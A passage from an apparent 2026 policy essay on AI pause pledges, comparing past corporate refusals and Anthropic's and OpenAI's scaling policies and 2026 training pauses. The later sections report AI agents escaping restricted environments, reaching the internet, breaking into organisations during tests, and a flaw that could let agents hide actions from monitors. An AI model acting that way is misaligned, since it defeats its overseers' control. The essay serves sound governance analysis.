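- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Developers would wait before using a powerful new model to improve later ones.
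- The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safeguards.

The last principle would do most to make restraint compulsory, because a developer could no longer resume training just because a competitor had caught up. Someone would still have to do the hardest work, which is choosing the limits and measuring whether safeguards have kept pace. Two reasonable measurements can differ widely, as the tests of Astra's biology safeguards show.

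Zvi supports the first two principles but doubts that they would constrain companies much. A company that treats risk reports as a formality could probably write one that satisfied the law, and the leading developers already test their models. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, thinks the proposals would still let AI progress speed up dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object that regulators can't reliably tell which models will become dangerous. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval.

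Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Their bill would avoid arguments about whether a particular safeguard is good enough, at least during the pause, but would also stop useful work that might be safe.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for its proposals. He suggests writing the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it publicly, which would test the company's position better than another essay would.

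A bill's chances may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Democratic leaders have joined calls for legislation, but Trump has dismissed such calls. If he vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two thirds of each house to override him.

### Who should set the limits

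Some people who don't think the military should carry out mass surveillance still object to Anthropic's refusal, because they don't want a company to make the decision. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which backed the government in court, says a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks that it can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", and that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war.

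This is a serious argument, because voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. But "veto" is too strong a word, since the Pentagon found other suppliers. It would fit better if Anthropic had been the only company with a capability the military badly needed. This is a problem for anyone who favours corporate restraint, because a refusal does most to stop a use when no other company can supply the capability, which is also when it takes the most power away from elected officials.

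Distrust of companies also leads some critics to want more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei proposed a slowdown while his own company was ahead of its competitors. Karpf wants regulation to change what companies find profitable.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) says the government must not punish a company for refusing to help with mass surveillance. But it thinks Americans' privacy should not depend on private negotiations between a few military officials and an AI company that might decide differently next time. It wants Congress to write limits on mass surveillance into law.

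EFF's position seems the strongest because it explains why the phrase "all lawful purposes" did not reassure Anthropic. The phrase protects people only as well as the law does. For example, American agencies have bought people's location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant, and an AI model could make those records far more useful by combining them with other data. If Congress banned this practice, Anthropic would not need its own clause against it. Until then, a company that drops its restriction leaves the decision to the agency that wants to use the data.

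### Whether official interest makes restraint last

Governments take far more interest in AI than they did in sterile seeds or Dick's rifles. There is a good argument that this interest will make AI restraint more durable. In the earlier example of two competing developers, each gained 2 by releasing a dangerous capability while the other held back. A government penalty of more than 2 for releasing would make both better off holding back, whatever each expected the other to do. If the government caught only half of violations, the penalty would have to be more than 4. Neither developer would need to trust its rival or give up its lead by acting first.

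Governments can bind a firm's competitors, which the firm cannot do itself. Amazon could not fine Clearview, and Anthropic cannot make Google delay a model. A law could also outlast a change of management, whereas a company can narrow its own promises when it is sold or when it revises its website.

A government that wants a capability can get around a company's refusal in ways that ordinary customers can't. It can threaten the company's other business, as the Pentagon did, and it has the money to bring in several new suppliers at once. It can also change the law, as states did when they passed secrecy laws to protect their suppliers of execution drugs.

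Rivalry with China strengthens the temptation to do this. Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom. Amodei instead wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, so that American developers have enough of a lead to be careful. The lead would give them more time, but a government might prefer to use it to get further ahead. An American law also would not bind the Chinese developers that publish their models' weights.

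Governments will therefore probably help some kinds of restraint and harm others, as the American government did with one company in 2026. They have good reason to support a developer that keeps hacking tools from criminals or model weights from foreign spies, and may even order a reluctant developer to do so, but they have much less reason to support one that withholds surveillance tools or weapons from them.

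A law that limited the government's own use of AI would help most with the second kind. Amodei's five principles would not limit that use, because they all set rules for developers. Even if Congress passed all five, the Pentagon could still insist on using Claude for any surveillance the law allows.

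## What past moratoria say about AI pause pledges

No American law yet requires a developer to stop training a dangerous model, so most restraint depends on promises. The most ambitious of these is the pause pledge, in which a developer promises to stop training or releasing models under stated danger or safety conditions.

Reference-class forecasting predicts whether a company will keep an AI pause pledge by starting with how often similar promises have held, before considering the company's leaders, finances and rivals. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended this approach because people who focus on the details of their own plans tend to be too optimistic. A family renovating its kitchen, for example, would ask how long other families' renovations took before studying the builder's schedule.

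The forecaster picks a set of past cases, called the reference class, works out how often the outcome occurred in it, and then adjusts for anything unusual about the new case. Choosing the class is the main difficulty. A pause pledge can be classed as a corporate refusal, a voluntary safety promise, a promise by a young company, or a promise that could cost the company its main income. Each description leads to a different set of cases and possibly a different success rate. A broader class has more cases, but they are less like the new one. A forecaster who already has an answer in mind can usually find a class that supports it.

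### Eight earlier refusals

Setting the rules before counting makes that harder. The table below covers firms that had publicly refused, by 2020, to sell a product or serve a class of buyer. A firm counts as having kept its promise if, within five years, neither it nor a company that took over the product had sold what an ordinary reader would think the firm had refused to sell. Users count as having got the capability anyway if anyone supplied them with the same product or a workable substitute in that time.

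The 2020 cutoff avoids a bias toward failures. Without it, a 2023 promise that a company had already dropped would count as a failure, while one still in force could not yet count as a success.

| Firm and year | What it withheld | Type of promise | Kept after five years? | Did users get it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monsanto, 1999 | Sterile seeds | Open-ended refusal to sell | Yes | No |
| Lundbeck, 2011 | Pentobarbital for executions | Open-ended end-use restriction | Yes, by its successor Akorn | Yes |
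| Pfizer, 2016 | Seven drugs for executions | Open-ended end-use restriction | Yes | Yes |
| Dick's, 2018 | Assault-style rifles | Open-ended refusal to sell | Yes | Yes |
| Walmart, 2019 | Handgun and some rifle ammunition | Open-ended refusal to sell | Yes | Yes |
| IBM, 2020 | General-purpose face recognition | Open-ended refusal to sell | No | Yes |
| Amazon, 2020 | Face recognition for police | One year, then open-ended | Yes | Yes |
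| Microsoft, 2020 | Face recognition for American police | Until Congress passed a suitable law | Yes | Yes |

Hospira is missing because it left the market without promising anything, and GPT-2 because OpenAI expected to publish the full model eventually.

Some of these entries are debatable. IBM fails because of its 2023 contract with the British Home Office, but if one accepts its argument that the system was not "general-purpose", all eight firms kept their word. Monsanto passes because the rule is based on sales. By 2005 its website had narrowed the promise to food crops, which would count against it under a rule that barred any weakening of the wording. Dick's might also have a failure if the table included its 2012 decision to remove the rifles from its main stores, because it sold them through another of its chains until 2018.

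Still, firms kept seven of these eight promises. Only Monsanto's promise coincided with users going without the technology, and its product was at least five years from market.

### Laplace's rule

Seven out of eight is 87.5%, but it would be rash to expect exactly that rate in future after so few cases. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a correction. If k of n past cases succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is

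(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula follows from assuming that, before we look at any cases, every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones. For the eight refusals, the chance that a firm keeps its promise is (7 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 80%. The chance that users go without the capability is (1 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 20%.

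The estimate changes as the class gets closer to an AI pause pledge:

| Reference class | Promises kept | Laplace estimate | 90% range for the true rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All eight refusals | 7 of 8 | 80% | 57–96% |
| Refusals that gave up substantial existing sales (Dick's, Walmart) | 2 of 2 | 75% | 37–98% |
| Promises with a stated condition (Microsoft) | 1 of 1 | 67% | 22–97% |
| Promises with a stated condition that affect the firm's core product | 0 of 0 | 50% | 5–95% |
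| The same, adding Anthropic's 2023 pause pledge | 0 of 1 | 33% | 3–78% |

The estimate falls by 30 percentage points from the first row to the fourth because there are fewer real cases, so the two imaginary ones count for more. The number of broken promises does not increase. The fourth row has no real cases because none of the older firms made a conditional promise about the product that supported most of its business, as an AI developer does when it pledges to pause. The 50% in that row is therefore just our starting assumption.

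The last row includes a promise that Anthropic made in 2023 and dropped in 2026. It breaks the five-year rule, and we can't learn much from a single case, but it is the closest comparison available.

Laplace's rule also assumes that the cases are independent. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made their announcements within four days of each other, under the same public pressure, so they may be closer to one case than three. The estimate changes with how the same facts are divided into cases. Counting each industry once gives 83% if face recognition is treated as a success and 67% if it isn't. Counting each of the roughly twenty drug makers that objected to executions separately, and assuming all of them kept their word, raises the estimate to about 93%.

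A worse problem is that these eight cases are famous. We know how they turned out because journalists and campaigners wrote about them. A random sample of corporate promises might look very different.

### Restraint and failures that nobody notices

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, thinks we underestimate how often people hold back from a technology. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he surveys many possible cases. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, for example, and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military research agency, ended a ten-year project to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

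Maas argues that cases of restraint are easy to miss because a dangerous weapon that nobody built may be mentioned only in a footnote. Even when historians find an abandoned project, they may assume its sponsors gave it up because it would never have worked. Sometimes they are right, but Maas finds a few cases in which the sponsors seem to have worried about risk, treaties or public opinion.

His survey is good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever they can. It is weaker evidence about pause pledges, because most of his examples involve governments and many involve no promise. Some were also accidental. For example, investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

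Maas doubts that the history transfers easily to AI. Restraint was easier when a technology took many years to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. AI developers have products to sell at every stage, and several companies are developing similar models.

Failures can also go unnoticed. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for most of the next two decades. A company can break a promise in secret, or it can edit the promise on its website and hope few people compare the versions. Outsiders noticed Monsanto's change of wording partly because a campaign group had kept an email. A company may also technically keep its promise while a reseller supplies the buyer it promised not to supply.

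We can estimate how much this matters. Let s be the chance that we hear about a promise that a firm kept, and f the chance that we hear about one that it broke. Then

true ratio of kept to broken = observed ratio × f/s

The observed ratio of kept to broken promises is seven to one. If broken promises are twice as likely as kept ones to become known, the true ratio is fourteen to one, and firms keep 93% of their promises. If broken promises are half as likely, firms keep 78%, and if they are a fifth as likely, 58%.

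Maas asks about technologies that nobody built, and there the missing cases are probably mostly successes. Among public corporate promises, failures seem more likely to be missing, because a company has good reason to advertise a promise it is keeping but little reason to announce that it has quietly stopped. So 80% is probably somewhat too high even for ordinary corporate refusals.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

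The best-known AI pause pledge was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) divided AI models into AI Safety Levels, each with required precautions. The levels were loosely based on those that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the day, and Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to operate and copy themselves without human help.

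Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could put the matching precautions in place. "Scaling" meant making models more capable, with either more computing power or better methods. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a document about British government proposals, the company called the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy.

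Under the 2023 policy, when Anthropic judged how much risk a model added, it also would not accept the model's potential to cause a catastrophe just because another company's language model could cause one. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global disaster that Anthropic's AI could help prevent.

Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version of the policy allowed the company to lower its precautions if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. The change was in a footnote, and many people continued to think the promise was unconditional.

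The RSP did affect what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company activated its Level 3 precautions, including classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In a post on the policy's successes and failures, Anthropic credits the RSP with pushing it to develop these safeguards (Anthropic 2026). But also in May 2025, it stopped requiring its Level 3 security to protect against model theft by sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that few employees could steal a model and that they did not add much risk. That change may have been sensible, but Anthropic was setting a standard that it also had to meet.

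On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and dropped the pause commitment, which had lasted 29 months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

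This is the "someone else will" argument again. It has some force because rivals were close behind. But Anthropic wrote in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise before having to choose between pausing and falling behind, so we don't know what it would have done.

Anthropic had other reasons as well. Its thresholds had turned out much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The company also doubted that it could reach the highest levels of security alone, citing a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

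Williams and Freund describe another problem with strict promises. If crossing a threshold forces a company to adopt very expensive precautions or stop work, the company has a reason not to admit crossing it. The company may therefore be less honest in its risk assessments.

### What the new policy still requires

Anthropic's February policy still includes two promises to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams.

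If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

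In the remaining case, where a careless competitor is close behind, the policy does not promise to delay, although this is when pausing would most harm the developer's competitive position. A rival matched Claude Mythos Preview on one hacking test within about a month, so this exception could easily apply most of the time.

Anthropic can still choose to pause. In April it added a sentence to its policy making this explicit, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). By July the policy was in its ninth version and still had an appendix on competitors.

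Critics think the rewrite damaged the company's credibility. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the rewrite a broken commitment. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document and had published a procedure for changing it, but people usually understand a promise to stop under certain conditions as a promise not to remove those conditions when they become inconvenient.

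Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first, but came to view the new policy more favourably. They had never thought a pause very likely, and preferred that Anthropic state honestly what it would do rather than make a promise it would not keep. They also liked its new commitment to publish risk reports every three to six months, which would cover some models it uses only internally. However, Anthropic still decides what to redact and mostly evaluates itself.

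Their preference for honesty seems right, though if Anthropic had broken the old promise, everyone could have seen that something had gone wrong. A report that describes a high risk and then justifies continuing is much easier to ignore.

### OpenAI's framework and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI has a similar document, the Preparedness Framework, which it first published in 2023. It defines levels of dangerous capability, the highest being "Critical", and the safeguards each level requires. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

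These conditions narrow the exception, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. GovAI's doubts about measuring a rival's safeguards also apply here.

The widest pause pledge dates from May 2024, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* quotes their promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

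Read on its own, the Seoul promise is stronger than anything in Anthropic's 2026 policy because it makes no exception for careless rivals. But the commitments are voluntary, each company sets its own thresholds, and the signatories noted that their approaches might "evolve in the future". A company could therefore raise a threshold it found inconvenient. Anthropic's rewrite is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the Seoul promise, but it is probably compatible with the wording.

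The three texts would be easier to test if the companies had agreed on what counts as "intolerable". They can redefine that term more easily than Monsanto could have redefined "sterile seed".

### The pauses of 2026

Developers did stop some work in 2026. OpenAI's stoppages are the best documented:

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Tests on which OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Announced 7 August; full length not disclosed | Release of Astra on 3 September |
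| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results | Two weeks | Training resumed in August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same two events | On hold until 28 August | The run restarted under new requirements |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days from 20 September | Work resumed on 1 October |

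The Astra slowdown is the best evidence that a pledge can work, because OpenAI changed its plans after finding that a model might trigger a rule it had already written. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called the slowdown one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model's development over security.

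But the interruption was short. OpenAI later concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and released it 27 days after announcing the slowdown, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had not published an earlier release date, so we can't tell how much the slowdown delayed Astra.

The two-week pause in reinforcement learning had more than one cause. Altman linked it to OpenAI's commitment to step in when capabilities outpace safety, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, but the Hugging Face incident would have given any company a strong reason to inspect its systems. OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs and tests while the largest run was on hold. It did not answer reporters who asked when the pause had begun, according to The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging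 Face during testing*. Outsiders first heard about the pause on 18 August, when its length was already fixed.

In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they succeeded in several ways, finding unknown software flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and restarted training.

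This is a good use of a pause, because OpenAI looked for specific faults and found real ones. But it also decided for itself when it had fixed enough. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after the event. The day before the announcement, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

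On 31 August Anthropic also announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. In July it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes incidents at Anthropic as similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe. In November the company delayed its next model.

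### Pausing after weakening the promise

Anthropic paused some training six months after dropping its commitment to pause, and OpenAI paused after giving itself more freedom to respond to rivals. One might conclude that pledges make no difference.

That conclusion is too strong, because the developers had much better reasons to stop than before. By the summer of 2026, models were breaking into real companies' systems, which they had not done when Anthropic wrote its first policy. We also can't observe what the developers would have done under the older promises, and perhaps they would have stopped for longer.

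It seems that an embarrassing incident can make a company act faster than a threshold can. Nobody at OpenAI needed to debate whether a break-in at Hugging Face was serious, whereas Anthropic spent years unsure whether its models had crossed its biological thresholds. An incident also gives engineers a specific problem to fix. The disadvantage is that a pledge triggered by an accident takes effect only after the harm, so it can't protect against an accident that nobody survives.

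A voluntary pause may also be easier to start because the company has no obligation to continue it. If OpenAI had promised in September to wait until outsiders approved its repairs, it might have waited much longer, or been slower to announce a pause. Williams and Freund found the same trade-off in Anthropic's thresholds. Stricter consequences make a pause more valuable once it begins, but give the company more reason to deny that one is needed.

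### Which promises are easier to keep

Most of the older promises were simple. Dick's named a kind of rifle, and Pfizer named seven products and one forbidden use, so neither company had to measure a hidden danger to know whether its promise applied. Anthropic's 2023 pledge depended on such a measurement, and the company dropped the pledge partly because the result was vague.

The wording of a pause pledge needs to be both broad and clear, which IBM's "general-purpose" was not. For example, a developer that promised only to pause "pre-training" could still make an existing model far more capable through reinforcement learning.

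Tying the end of the restraint to a condition the company does not control also seems to help. Microsoft was waiting for a law it could not pass itself. Amazon, by contrast, had to decide what to do when its year ran out, and a company with more to lose might have let the moratorium expire. The equivalent for an AI pause would be to make restarting depend on evaluators the developer does not control. *The Voluntary Brake* (2026), a newsletter essay, compares this to aviation, where a manufacturer's confidence in a new aircraft is not enough to put it into service.

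Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators, who would make a broken pledge much easier to discover. Access alone, however, would not give the evaluators the power to keep a training run switched off.

Exceptions for rivals are harder to judge because none of the eight older promises had one. Dick's kept its promise while competitors went on selling rifles, but it could lose those sales and remain a large sporting goods chain. A frontier developer that let its rivals move ahead for a year might not remain at the frontier. A promise with no exception is therefore more impressive but may be less believable when such a developer makes it.

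The low cost of the older promises, especially to Pfizer and Microsoft, explains their success at least as well as their wording does. An AI pledge would cost more to keep, however well it was drafted.

### Whether a short pause is a moratorium

OpenAI's September pause was a moratorium in the loose sense that the company announced it would stop something for a time. It differed greatly from a refusal to sell, because OpenAI kept serving its customers, always intended to resume training, and did so in 11 days. A five-year test of whether the company kept its word makes no sense for such a pause, and counting it as a success alongside Pfizer's would inflate the estimate for long pledges.

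Temporary halts by scientists are a closer comparison. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the halt with safety rules. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in work on making bird flu spread more easily between mammals, but it lasted a year. Nobody expected either halt to be permanent, so the sensible test was whether people used the time to make the work safer.

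OpenAI's September pause passes that test at least partly, because OpenAI found and repaired ways for its agents to escape. But Amodei thinks that to greatly reduce the danger, developers need an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning totaled 25 days, about 7% of one year.

If OpenAI's agents escape again, the company will quite likely stop some training for a few days or weeks, because it has done so twice. Its record is much weaker evidence that it would pause training for a year while competitors continued, which no frontier developer has yet tried.
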